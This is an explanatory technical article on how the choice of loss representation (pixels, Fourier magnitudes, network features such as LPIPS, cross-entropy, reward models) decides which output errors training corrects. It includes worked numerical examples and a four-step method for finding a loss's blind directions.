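# How the representation in which a loss is computed decides which errors training corrects

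## What a loss function compares and what it ignores

A loss function is a formula that turns the difference between a model's output and the desired output into a single number. Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it computes, until the loss is small. The only information guiding this adjustment is the loss and how it changes when the parameters change, so training does not correct an error that has no effect on the loss. How much an error changes the loss depends on the form in which the formula compares the output with the desired output.

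During training, the network computes an output from an input in the training data, and the loss compares that output with the target, the known right answer for the input. Backpropagation then computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter increased. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a small step against the gradient, and the process repeats. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that, in practice, each step uses the average gradient over a small random batch of examples instead of the whole data set.

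### The loss as a distance in a representation

Most losses fit one pattern:

$$L = d\big(\varphi(\text{output}),\ \varphi(\text{target})\big)$$

Here φ is the loss representation, the form in which the formula compares output and target, and d measures the distance between them in that form. The notation goes back to *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution* (Johnson, Alahi and Li, 2016), where φ stood for a network pretrained to classify images. It can also stand for any other transformation, or for no transformation.

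The gradient reaches the parameters only through φ, so if a change in the output leaves φ(output) the same, the loss stays the same and no gradient arises to undo the change. A change that leaves the loss the same, or almost the same, is a blind direction of the loss. A loss is invariant to a type of change if that change does not alter its value. For example, a loss is invariant to shifts if moving a picture sideways does not alter the loss. Whether this is a defect depends on whether the picture's position matters for its intended use.

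With pixels, φ does nothing. An image is a list of N brightness values, and d is usually the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between corresponding values:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$$

With network features, φ is what the inner layers of an already trained network compute from the image, such as responses to edges and textures. A distance between these features is called a perceptual loss because it is meant to match human judgment more closely than a pixel distance does. *Image metrics*, a chapter of an MIT textbook on computational photography, notes that a small shift changes these distances only slightly, much as it would a person's judgment, and that they carry over any biases the network acquired in training.

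Frequencies are another choice. The Fourier transform rewrites an image or a sound as a sum of waves, from slow ones that carry broad areas of light and dark to fast ones that carry edges and texture. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is where its crests sit in space or time. A loss can compare both or only the magnitudes. (Comparing both by plain squared difference changes nothing, since by Parseval's theorem the result equals the pixel error.)

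A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position in a text it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the n positions:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

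The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with continuations of "It is raining", among them "outside" and "banana tree". If the next word in the training text is "outside" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is 0.69. At a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. The formula uses only the probability of the actual token, so the loss is 4.6 whether the model put the remaining 99% on "outdoors" or on "banana".

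Many goals, such as a helpful answer, have no single target text, so the comparison is replaced by a reward model, a network trained on human or AI judgments to score outputs. In the common design, described by Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a language model processes the prompt and the answer, and a small added layer turns its final internal state into one number. That internal state serves as φ, and training raises the score instead of lowering a distance. The score is a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that training improves in place of the real goal. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the score is only an estimate of human preference from a limited set of comparisons, but training treats it as the objective. Squared error and cross-entropy are also proxies, though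 less obviously, because people lower them to achieve some other goal.

Developers often add several losses together. *Rethinking Satellite Image Restoration for Onboard AI* (2026) trains one network on a weighted sum of a pixel difference (weight 1.0), a widely used perceptual loss called LPIPS (0.5) and a difference between Fourier transforms (0.1). The use of three terms suggests that none of them alone captures what the developers wanted.

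### One picture, three errors, one score

In the blog post *Comparing images in frequency domain*, Bart Wronski damaged a standard test photograph in three ways. He shifted one copy by a single pixel up and to the left, added mild noise to another, and strongly blurred the third. He set the amounts so that all three had the same squared error against the original, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of about 22.5 decibels. PSNR expresses the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale, relative to the largest possible pixel value, and a higher PSNR means less error. At 22.5 decibels, a typical pixel is off by about 7.5% of the full brightness range. All three copies fall well below the 30 decibels that Wronski gives as the usual threshold for an acceptable image.

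The shifted copy of the image looks identical to the original, the noisy one looks slightly grainy, and the blurred one has clearly lost detail. A network trained on squared error gets the same score for producing any of them.

Under squared error, a blurred or even blank image can score better than a sharp one that is slightly misplaced. Take a row of black pixels, each worth 0, with one white pixel worth 1. If a network draws the white pixel one place too far to the right, it gets two pixels wrong, for a total squared error of 2. Leaving the white pixel out gives an error of only 1. Smearing it into two half-grey pixels, one in the right place and one beside it, gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A network that cannot tell exactly where an edge belongs can therefore reduce its expected error by blurring the edge.

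In a classic demonstration in *Mean Squared Error*, Wang and Bovik (2009) distorted a portrait of Einstein in several ways. Versions with altered contrast, altered overall brightness, either of two kinds of noise, heavy JPEG compression or blur all had an MSE between 306 and 313, though some look fine and others terrible. Small sideways shifts that hardly anyone would notice had MSEs of 871 and 873. Wang and Bovik trace this to implicit assumptions in the use of squared error. One is that the arrangement of the pixels does not matter. Shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way leaves the MSE between them unchanged, because the formula never compares a pixel with its neighbours. Another assumption is that every pixel matters equally.

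The review *Fundus Image Quality Assessment and Enhancement* (2025) finds the same pattern in photographs of the retina, where MSE and PSNR change when an image is darkened or displaced but barely change when it is blurred or spotted. A doctor can read a slightly dark or displaced image more easily than a blurred one.

No information is lost in any of these cases. The pixel representation keeps everything, and the MSE is zero only when two images are identical. The MSE does penalize the blur, but only as much as it penalizes a harmless shift. *Image metrics* calls a metric "a hypothesis about what matters," and under the MSE these two errors matter equally.

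### Discarded, underweighted or averaged away

A loss can miss an error for different reasons, and it helps to keep them apart because they call for different repairs.

Sometimes φ maps two different outputs to the same representation, so the distance between them is zero and the loss ignores the error. Wronski's post gives the example of a loss that compares only the magnitudes of the frequencies. Shifting a photograph changes the phases but not the magnitudes (provided the pixels that leave at one edge return at the other), so the shifted photograph now scores as perfect. That may be welcome, but Wronski then set every phase in the photograph to zero, and the result also scored as perfect even though it was unrecognisable. Lambert describes a similar problem in outcome reward models, which learn to predict whether a worked solution will end in the correct answer. Their training labels depend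 only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches it through faulty steps gets the same label as a sound one. Once φ has removed the difference between two outputs, reweighting what remains cannot restore it.

Other errors survive φ but add little to the loss. Natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies, with power falling roughly as one over the square of the frequency. A wave at ten times the frequency therefore has about a hundredth of the power, and losing it completely adds no more to the squared error than a 10% error in the amplitude of the slower wave. *Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* (Degeorge, Couairon and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect in an image generator trained with a pixel loss. The generator's images had about 20% more power than real photographs in the low and middle frequencies and nearly 60% less at the finest scales.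 In another of the paper's experiments, a small network trained on artificial images made of one slow wave and one fast wave learned the slow wave quickly but never produced the fast one.

The loss is probably not the only cause here, since neural networks tend to learn slow variations before fast ones anyway. But when Degeorge and colleagues kept the network and swapped in a loss that evens out the frequencies, errors early in training were lower in both the low and the high band. Later in training, the pixel loss gave lower errors, and a schedule that moved from one loss to the other did best. Changing the weights also has drawbacks. In *Log Focal Frequency Loss for Bioimage Restoration*, Zhang, Leclech and colleagues (2026) added a rebalanced frequency loss to a network that removes noise from microscope images of zebrafish embryos. PSNR rose from 33.7 to about 34.1, but the LPIPS distance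 got worse, from 0.245 to at least 0.266.

An error can also produce a large loss where it occurs but barely change the average over many correct parts. Suppose a model writes a thousand tokens and gives the right digit in a phone number a probability of only 0.01. The loss at that position is 4.6, as above, but it adds just 0.0046 to the average over the text, even though a wrong digit makes the phone number useless. Images have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that in microscopy a few small bright structures contain the biological information, while dark background fills most of the frame. Computing the loss on network features instead of pixels does not by itself solve this, because averaging over the frame still dilutes errors in those structures.

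Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, study how Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, copy strings of zeros and ones. They prove that if a model from a broad class of Transformers copies one endless string with complete certainty, it must copy some other strings wrongly even though its average loss on them approaches zero as they get longer. The gradient on those strings also approaches zero, so training stops correcting the mistake. The researchers also tested models on a string of zeros and on the same string with a 1 at the end. As the strings grew, the average losses on the two converged, while the chance of copying the second correctly collapsed. This happened in a small Transformer built for the task and, with noisier measurements, in Google's Gemma 3 4B. The proof concerns very long strings under idealised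 conditions, and it does not establish how often the problem occurs in ordinary text.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) reports a measurement by Fang and colleagues on ordinary text, which separated out the roughly 9% of tokens whose prediction depends heavily on distant context. Lower loss on those tokens was strongly associated with better performance on practical tasks, with a correlation of about −0.96. On the other 91% the correlation was close to zero, so an average over all tokens consists mostly of losses that are nearly unrelated to task performance.

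### Errors on inputs that never occur in training

Whatever the choice of φ, the loss also depends on which examples are in the data set. Training minimizes the average loss over these examples, which textbooks such as *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) call empirical risk minimization. Rare inputs carry little weight in that average, and absent inputs carry none. If a photo-restoration model trains only on daylight pictures and fails on night ones, computing the loss on features instead of pixels changes the loss for every daylight picture but adds no night pictures to the data set.

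*Local Support Learning* (Ben-Kish, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a gate, a small component that decides whether an input should pass through newly trained weights. The gate should open only for inputs that resemble the new training data. If a trained gate is altered so that it also opens in a region with no training inputs, the value of the training objective stays exactly the same, so the objective gives no reason to prefer the original gate. Which gate training produces depends on other factors, such as the type of function the gate uses or the optimizer. The solution is different data, or a model that behaves cautiously on unfamiliar inputs.

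Errors that depend on φ are easier to detect because the outputs containing them are already available to measure. Anyone who trains a model against a loss has to work out the loss's blind directions, then choose a representation in which the errors that matter are large. That representation will have blind directions too, so they must also measure the same outputs in another representation, which is an alternative-domain check. If the training score keeps improving while the check gets worse, they have to find out which is closer to the real goal, and change the loss or stop training accordingly.

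## How to work out which errors a loss cannot see

Anyone who knows the formula of a loss can find many of its blind directions before training begins. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the changes to an output that the loss representation φ erases.
2. For small changes, calculate how strongly φ responds in each direction.
3. Where several answers could be right, find the single answer with the lowest expected loss.
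4. Check what the loss averages over, and with what weights.

### Step 1: List the changes that φ erases

Many invariances follow from the definition of φ. A loss computed on greyscale versions of images is unaffected by any colour change that leaves brightness the same. If φ multiplies the output by a matrix A, it removes exactly the changes v for which Av = 0, because A(y + v) then equals Ay for every output y. These changes form the null space of A, which contains nonzero changes whenever φ returns fewer numbers than the output contains.

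Siahkoohi and Alemohammad (2026), in *Priors learned from legacy reconstructions inherit undetectable overconfidence*, look for changes to the ground that leave the measurements unchanged in seismic imaging and groundwater studies, where a matrix describes how the ground produces the measurements. These changes make up the matrix's null space. If the matrix is small enough, a standard factorisation called the singular value decomposition gives the whole null space. If the matrix exists only as a computer program, they run the program on trial directions and record those that produce almost no response. This gives a lower bound on how much the measurements miss.

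Some changes of representation erase nothing. The discrete Fourier transform turns N pixel values x into N complex coefficients X, each of which holds the magnitude and phase of one wave. In its orthonormal form, which includes a scaling factor of 1/√N, Parseval's theorem says that the total energy stays the same:

$$\sum_{n}|x_n|^2 = \sum_{k}|X_k|^2$$

Because the Fourier transform is linear, Parseval's theorem also applies to the difference between an output and its target. Squared error on the full Fourier coefficients therefore equals squared error on the pixels. The transform acts like a rotation, which does not change the distance between two points. In *Comparing images in frequency domain*, Bart Wronski reports seeing at least two papers that used this squared difference as a "frequency loss" and credited it with better results. Any improvement must have come from something else,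 such as tuning.

A new representation therefore changes what training corrects only if it drops information, gives some components more weight than others, or comes with a different distance. (The sum of absolute differences, for example, does change under rotation.)

A four-pixel example shows what happens when the representation drops the Fourier phases. The target is [1, 0, 0, 0]. Guess A shifts the bright pixel by one place, to [0, 1, 0, 0], and guess B blurs it, to [0.5, 0.5, 0, 0]. The four Fourier magnitudes are all 0.5 for both the target and A. B's magnitudes are 0.5, 0.354, 0 and 0.354, so their squared differences from the target's are 0, 0.021, 0.25 and 0.021.

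| Squared error computed on | A (shifted) | B (blurred) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 2 | 0.5 |
| Full Fourier coefficients | 2 | 0.5 |
| Fourier magnitudes only | 0 | 0.29 |

A is worse than B on pixels but better on magnitudes. Giving some frequencies more weight could not have reversed the ranking. The error in B, [−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0], is half the error in A, [−1, 1, 0, 0], so under any linear φ the squared error of A is four times that of B, unless both are zero. Taking magnitudes can reverse the ranking because it is nonlinear.

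Taking magnitudes also erases differences other than shifts. The signal [0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5] also has four magnitudes of 0.5, so its loss is 0 even though it looks nothing like a single bright pixel.

If φ is a trained network, its formula is too complicated to read the invariances from it. A practical substitute is to list changes that should affect the loss and changes that should not, apply them to real outputs in increasing amounts, and record when the loss responds. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) proposes doing this with affine transformations, such as shifts, rotations and changes of scale, and comparing the results with the smallest changes that people can detect. None of the metrics in the study, which included several deep networks, reproduced all the human thresholds or even ranked the transformations in the human order of sensitivity.

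### Step 2: Calculate the response to small changes

A list contains only the changes that someone thought of. For small changes, calculus can find the others. The Jacobian J of φ is the matrix of its derivatives, which give the rate at which each number in the representation changes with each number in the output. For a small change ε to an output y, φ(y + ε) is approximately φ(y) + Jε, so the squared distance between the two representations is

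$$\|\varphi(y+\varepsilon)-\varphi(y)\|^2 \approx \varepsilon^\top J^\top J\,\varepsilon$$

If y equals the target, this is the loss that the error ε causes. The matrix JᵀJ has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, each with a number λ, its eigenvalue. An error of length r along an eigenvector produces a loss of about λr². The loss is therefore least sensitive to errors along the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and most sensitive to errors along those with the largest. For pixels every eigenvalue is 1, and by Parseval's theorem the same is true of the full Fourier transform.

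The Jacobian also matters when the output is far from the target. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the output is 2Jᵀ(φ(y) − φ(target)). If Jv = 0 for some direction v, this gradient has no component along v, however large the loss is.

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of a robot at position (3, 4) that measures its distance to a beacon at (0, 0) as 5 metres. φ turns two coordinates into one distance, and its Jacobian is [0.6, 0.8]. The eigenvalues of JᵀJ are 1, for steps straight away from the beacon, and 0, for steps at right angles to that, along (0.8, −0.6). A 10-centimetre step in this blind direction changes the measured distance by only about 1 millimetre. A second distance sensor with a beacon in another direction would detect the step. An alternative-domain check can likewise detect errors that a loss misses, provided that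 the check and the loss do not share the blind direction.

The Jacobian test is reliable only for small errors. An error of a full metre in the robot's blind direction changes the distance by 10 centimetres, which the sensor would detect. The test can also predict a loss for a large error that the loss cannot see, as in the four-pixel example. At the target [1, 0, 0, 0], the magnitude loss has one blind direction, [0, 1, 0, −1]. For the shift from the target to guess A, the Jacobian formula predicts a loss of 1.5, but the true loss is 0. The Jacobian test alone would therefore miss the invariance to shifts that step 1 reveals.

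For a one-megapixel greyscale image, JᵀJ has a trillion entries, too many to store. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, avoid storing the matrix by using power iteration, which requires only its product with an image. They start with random noise, multiply it by JᵀJ, rescale it to length 1 and repeat. The image converges to the direction with the largest eigenvalue. To find the direction with the smallest, they subtract the largest eigenvalue from the diagonal of the matrix and run the iteration again.

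### Testing the predictions on people

Berardino and colleagues then tested whether these directions match human vision. If φ represents images as people do, the direction with the largest eigenvalue should be the easiest distortion to notice, and the one with the smallest should be the hardest. They computed these two directions, which they call eigen-distortions, for six photographs. In each trial, a participant saw the original and a distorted copy for one second each, in random order, and chose the one that looked more distorted. After 120 trials per distortion, the researchers estimated how strong the distortion had to be for the participant to choose correctly 75% of the time. A better model should produce a larger gap between the strengths needed for the two distortions.

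The first experiment, with ten participants, tested six layers of VGG16, a network trained to recognise objects. The early layers predicted human sensitivity better than the deeper ones. As the layers got deeper, the distortions that each layer predicted would be hardest to notice generally became easier to see. A loss on the deeper layers therefore barely penalises some errors that people notice, which is a concern because many perceptual losses use VGG16 features.

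The second experiment used three models fitted to a database of human ratings of distorted images: a general-purpose network with 436,908 parameters, a reweighted VGG16, and a model of early visual processing with only 12 parameters. On ratings held back from training, they did about equally well, with correlations of 0.86, 0.84 and 0.82. But when 19 people looked at the eigen-distortions, the 12-parameter model predicted their sensitivity far better than the other two, which did somewhat worse than the early layers of the original VGG16. The held-back ratings had not revealed this weakness, probably because they covered the same kinds of distortion as the training ratings.

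Six photographs are a small sample, and the method examines only the two most extreme directions for each. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* that two models can match at these extremes and differ elsewhere. They instead search for a pair of distortions whose predicted relative visibility differs most across a group of models. In four related models of early vision, random distortions gave nearly the same ratio of sensitivities, while the optimised pair gave clearly different ratios. Someone choosing between candidate losses could use such a pair to test which comes closest to human judgment.

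Blind directions can also be useful. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, deliberately built an image distance with many of them. They took DINOv2, a vision network trained without human ratings, and used JᵀJ to measure how strongly its final output responds to each of the 384 directions in its early features. Their distance mainly compares images along the 64 directions with the strongest response. Each image patch contains 588 pixel values, so this comparison leaves out at least 89% of the directions in which the pixels could change slightly. Averaged over four standard databases, the distance still agreed with human ratings better than the 15 others tested. In one test, JPEG compression and colour noise had almost the same pixel error, but people rated the compressed image much worse. The new distance was four times larger for the compressed image, because the colour noise mostly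 changed features that the distance leaves out.

The same property makes the distance risky as a training loss. Saini and colleagues constructed images that differed from the originals mostly in the ignored directions. Their distance scored these images only 1.23 times as high as images with random changes of equal pixel error, while LPIPS, the perceptual loss from the previous section, scored them 14.5 times as high. They warn that optimising directly against the distance can exploit the directions it discards. A distance can therefore agree closely with human ratings and still be unsafe to train on, because the rated images may contain few of the kinds of error that training could produce.

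### Step 3: Find the answer with the lowest expected loss

An input can often have several right answers. For example, a blurry photograph may match many sharp ones. A network that must give one answer minimizes its average loss by giving some compromise between them, and the choice of loss determines which compromise.

Let Y be the correct answer, which is uncertain, and x the prediction. The derivative of the expected squared error E[(x − Y)²] with respect to x is 2(x − E[Y]), so the error is smallest when x is the mean of Y. With absolute error, raising x slightly increases the error for every outcome below x and reduces it for every outcome above. These effects balance when half the probability lies on each side, so the best prediction is the median.

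*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) compares forecasters on 100,000 simulated daily prices of a volatile asset. One knows how the prices are generated and always forecasts the true mean for the next day. Another forecasts 0.05 every day. The first has the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the constant forecast has a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. This happens because the prices are so skewed that their median is less than half their mean, and the median is the forecast that minimizes expected absolute error.

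In images, both losses can favour an answer that nobody would accept. Suppose a single white pixel is equally likely to be in any of four places. The expected errors are:

| Prediction | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| White pixel in one of the four places | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| All black | 1 | 1 |
| A quarter of full brightness everywhere | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Squared error is lowest for the grey smear, which is the mean of the four possible images. Absolute error is lowest for the empty image, because the median of every pixel is 0.

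When a squared error uses some other representation, the mean is the mean in that representation:

$$E\,\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(Y)\|^2 = \|\varphi(x)-E[\varphi(Y)]\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

Under squared error, the best output is the one whose representation is closest to the average representation of the possible answers. If a quantity is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 1,000, squared error on the raw values gives 337, and squared error on their logarithms gives about 21.5. Absolute error gives the median, 10, in both cases, because taking logarithms preserves the order of the values. The averaging caused by squared error also smooths the forecasts of weather models and pulls predicted text embeddings towards the average of several possible meanings. When the loss compares network features, there may be no image with the average features. The best output is then the image whose features come closest,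 and many different images may tie if φ erases some changes.

The averaging depends on the representation in which the loss compares the prediction with the target, which may differ from the representation the network outputs. If a network outputs logarithms but the loss converts them back before taking the squared error, the best output is the logarithm of the ordinary mean, or log 337 in the example. A theorem that Gneiting credits to Osband covers this case.

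Some goals are not the best answer under any loss of this kind. Gneiting's example is conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure of the average financial loss in the worst cases.

### Step 4: Check what the loss averages over

Whether averaging comes before or after the comparison affects which errors change the loss. If φ averages over an image first, errors in different places can cancel. For example, the target [1, 0, 0, 0] and the shifted guess [0, 1, 0, 0] have the same average brightness, so a loss on that average is zero. If the loss compares pixel by pixel and then averages, the errors cannot cancel, though many correct pixels can still dilute them.

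The final features of a deep network are partly averages of the first kind. Saini and colleagues found that the final features of DINOv2, which have lost much of the spatial detail, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with human ratings on one database, compared with 0.78 for its early features. Weighting the early features by their effect on the final output raised the correlation to 0.85.

The unit of averaging also affects how much each example counts. If a language model's loss is an average over all tokens, a document of 10,000 tokens counts a hundred times as much as one of 100. Averaging within each document first gives the two equal weight.

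Weights that depend on the right answer also change which prediction is best. Gneiting proves that multiplying a loss by a weight w(Y) has the same effect on the best answer as making the outcomes with high weights more common. For squared error, the best prediction changes from E[Y] to

$$\frac{E[\,w(Y)\,Y\,]}{E[\,w(Y)\,]}$$

Squared percentage error, for example, is squared error weighted by 1/Y², where Y is the right answer. If Y is equally likely to be 1 or 10, a prediction of 5.5 gives the lowest average squared error, but a prediction of about 1.09 gives the lowest average squared percentage error. A developer might choose percentages to treat small and large quantities alike and end up with a model that predicts far too low.

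Under squared error with fixed weights on pixels or frequencies, the best value for each component is still its mean, as long as every weight is above zero and the network is flexible enough to fit all the components. Extra weight on the high frequencies can make a network learn them sooner, or prioritize them when it cannot fit everything. But it cannot remove blur that comes from real uncertainty about where an edge belongs, because the mean of the possible images still minimizes the loss.

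### Why a larger weight does not correct a missed direction

When training neglects an error, an obvious remedy is to give the relevant loss term more weight. Rajput (2026), in *The Matching Principle*, shows when this cannot work. The paper concerns a penalty that developers add to the main loss, the task loss, to make a network less sensitive to changes in its input that do not affect the right answer, such as sensor noise. The penalty is

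$$\lambda\, E\big[\operatorname{Tr}(J^\top J\,\Sigma')\big]$$

In this formula, J is the Jacobian of the trained network's internal features with respect to its input, λ is the weight of the penalty, and the matrix Σ′ specifies which input directions the penalty covers. Suppose inputs will vary along some direction q when the model is in use, but the penalty does not cover q, so Σ′q = 0. Rajput proves that a small update that changes only the network's response to q does not change the penalty to first order. The derivative of the penalty contains the change in J multiplied by Σ′, and this product is zero because the change acts only along q. Any gradient that reduces the network's response to q must therefore come from the task loss.

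The result requires the network's features to depend smoothly on its parameters, and it covers only updates that affect the response to q alone. Real updates change many responses at once because those responses share parameters, so training on the covered directions could happen to reduce or increase sensitivity to q.

Rajput also proves a stronger result for a simplified linear model. If the model has a sensitivity of 1 to each of two input directions and the penalty covers only one of them, a penalty weight of λ = 10 reduces the sensitivity to that direction to 1/21, and it approaches zero as λ grows. The sensitivity to the other direction stays at 1 for every λ. A penalty that covers all directions equally leaves no sensitivity fixed in this way, though too large a weight can reduce accuracy on clean data.

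Rajput tested the theory on deep networks but did not prove it for them. In one experiment, images of clothing contained artificial noise along 16 known directions. Accuracy was 39.9% with no protection, 44.1% with the wrong directions blocked, 65.5% with all directions treated equally and 75.8% with the right ones blocked. This test removed the directions outright, and the differences between methods were less clear in ordinary training with a penalty. In another experiment, the method that did best on random noise did much worse against deliberate attacks than a method trained on such attacks. Both results fit the theory, but neither shows that the permanent floor exists in deep networks in general.

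Increasing the weight of the loss does not correct errors that the representation φ erases. Correcting them takes a different representation or another loss term.

### What the loss alone does not determine

The four steps describe the loss, but what a network learns also depends on its architecture. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) shows this for networks that restore damaged images. These networks train on squared error, so by step 3 they should output the mean of the possible originals. With a finite training set and no limits on the network, that mean would be a weighted average of whole training images. At low noise, the network would return the training image that best fits the input.

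Convolutional networks compute each pixel from a limited neighbourhood and apply the same rule everywhere in the image, so their best answer under a given loss differs from that of a network without these constraints. Nguyen and colleagues derived a formula for this answer. The formula builds the output from small patches of different training images, so it can produce pictures that are not averages of those images. For noise removal, they prove that in general no assumption about which images are likely would make this answer the mean of the possible originals. On several restoration tasks, the formula matched the outputs of three kinds of trained network to within a typical error of about 6% of the brightness range.

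Other terms in the loss matter most for errors that do not change the main term. Many imaging methods minimise the sum of a data term, which measures how well a reconstruction fits the measurements, and a penalty that favours plausible images. Siahkoohi and Alemohammad prove that where the data term is flat, the penalty alone determines the reconstruction. Two different true images that produce the same measurements therefore lead to the same reconstruction, and more data from the same instrument cannot show which image is right.

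The error can also spread to later models. A generative model trained on an archive of such reconstructions, with one best answer per measurement, learns the effects of the penalty as if they were facts about the world. In the idealised theory, the model's outputs then show no uncertainty in the directions that the instrument cannot measure. Networks trained on simulated seismic and groundwater data showed a milder form of this problem, in which their uncertainty ranges missed the true values more often in those directions than in the others. Siahkoohi and Alemohammad suggest two remedies, both of which use outside information. A few cases with known answers can show how wide the ranges should be, and a second instrument can measure some of the directions that the first one misses.

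## Choosing where to measure image error: pixels, features or latents

When training a network to restore or generate images, a developer can compare its output with the target as pixels, small windows of pixels, features from another network, or an autoencoder's compressed code. An adversarial loss uses no target and scores only how real the output looks. Developers often combine these losses, so it helps to know which errors each one corrects and which errors none of them correct.

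### Pixels and small windows

Pixel losses penalise every change in value, but they can penalise a slight displacement more than a visible blur, and they favour a compromise between sharp images when several fit the input. They suit tasks where each value is a measurement, such as a temperature map, or where the input leaves little doubt about the answer, but they are less suitable for pictures that people will look at. In *Loss Functions for Image Restoration with Neural Networks*, Zhao, Gallo and colleagues (2017) replaced a restoration network's squared error with losses modelled on human perception, kept the network the same, and got significantly better images.

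The best-known loss of that kind is structural similarity (SSIM), which Wang, Bovik and two colleagues published in 2004. It compares the two images window by window:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}$$

Here μ is the average brightness of a window, σ² its variance, σ_xy the covariance between the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and the loss is 1 minus the average over all windows. The first factor compares brightness and the second compares contrast and pattern.

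If a textured window has an average brightness of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, adding 0.1 to every pixel gives a mean squared error of 0.01, and so does replacing the whole window with its average grey. With the usual constants, the brighter window has an SSIM of 0.98 and the grey one an SSIM of 0.08. SSIM penalises lost texture heavily and changes in brightness only slightly. It also penalises displacement, because it compares each window with the one at the same position. It suits images that line up exactly with their targets and in which local contrast matters more than absolute values. As with other averages over an image, serious errors in small areas have little effect on the score.

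### Features of a trained network

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced LPIPS, the most widely used perceptual loss. Both images go through a network such as AlexNet or VGG, which learned to classify photographs. At each position in a layer, the network produces a list of numbers, one per channel. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, subtracts one image's list from the other's, multiplies each channel by a learned weight and squares the result. It then averages over positions and adds up the layers:

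$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0,hw})\big\|_2^2$$

To test whether such distances match human judgment, Zhang and colleagues showed people a small patch of a photograph and two distorted copies, and asked which copy was closer to the original. They collected 484,000 answers. A distance's score was the percentage of answers that picked the copy with the smaller distance to the original. Because people disagree, a typical person would score only 73.9%, while guessing would score 50%.

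| Distance | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Squared pixel error | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 63.1% |
| VGG features | 67.0% |
| SqueezeNet features | 68.6% |
| AlexNet features | 68.9% |
| Another person | 73.9% |

Measuring error in network features closes between a third and a little over half of the gap between pixel error and a human judge. Networks trained on other tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, did about as well. Networks with random weights did not improve much on pixel error, so the benefit comes largely from training. Zhang and colleagues found blur in most of the image pairs they looked at that were close by SSIM but far apart in network features.

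The advantage was less clear on the outputs of real image-processing software, where the three networks scored between 62.6% and 65.0%. Fitting only the channel weights to human judgments raised scores by up to 1.5 points. Retraining the whole network on those judgments improved its scores on the kinds of distortion used in training but lowered them on the real outputs. The patches were only 64 pixels wide, a size the researchers chose to keep people's attention on low-level detail. The test therefore gives little information about whether LPIPS penalises a wrong object in a large picture.

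Some of the errors that a feature loss misses follow from its formula. Scaling the list of channel values at each position to length 1 hides any change that multiplies them all by the same factor. Other missed errors depend on how the network was trained. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) constructs images that a network represents almost identically and tests whether people see them as alike. On small photographs, people's judgments matched the representations of one ResNet18, trained to withstand deliberate attacks, 96% of the time, but matched those of another version of the same architecture only 0.2% of the time. A loss computed on the second network's features would be low for some outputs that look nothing like the target.

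### Which network and which layer

Most developers choose the network for a perceptual loss because someone else used it. *A Systematic Performance Analysis of Deep Perceptual Loss Networks* (Pihlgren, Nikolaidou and colleagues, 2023) compares 14 networks, each at four depths, on four tasks. One task was to predict the human judgments collected by Zhang and colleagues. The other three used the networks' features as a loss to train models that enlarge photographs, trace roads in aerial images, or compress images into codes for a later classifier.

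The choice of layer mattered at least as much as the choice of network. The best layer of the worst network did about as well as the worst layer of the best network. The earliest layer was usually best for enlarging photographs. For the compressed codes, the last layer was usually best on animals and vehicles from ImageNet, the collection the networks had been trained on, while a middle layer was usually best on photographs of house numbers. Pihlgren and colleagues suggest that late layers specialise in the categories of the original training data and transfer less well to other kinds of image.

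Higher accuracy at classifying ImageNet did not make a network better as a loss. Three older VGG networks had the best average ranks, followed by the small SqueezeNet, and all ten others averaged eighth place or worse. Those ten included a fourth VGG network, which used batch normalisation (a step that rescales features during training). Its original training had also used a different learning rate, so the cause of its lower rank is unclear. Pihlgren and colleagues recommend trying several layers of a VGG network first, then layers at similar depths in other networks if computing time allows.

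The result for enlargement depends partly on how the researchers scored it. They used PSNR and SSIM, which both favour low-level accuracy, and also used PSNR to choose which version of each model to keep. In the 2016 study by Johnson and colleagues on which this task was based, a model trained with a perceptual loss scored lower than a competing model on PSNR and SSIM, but people preferred its images by a wide margin. An early layer may therefore give the best PSNR without giving the images people prefer.

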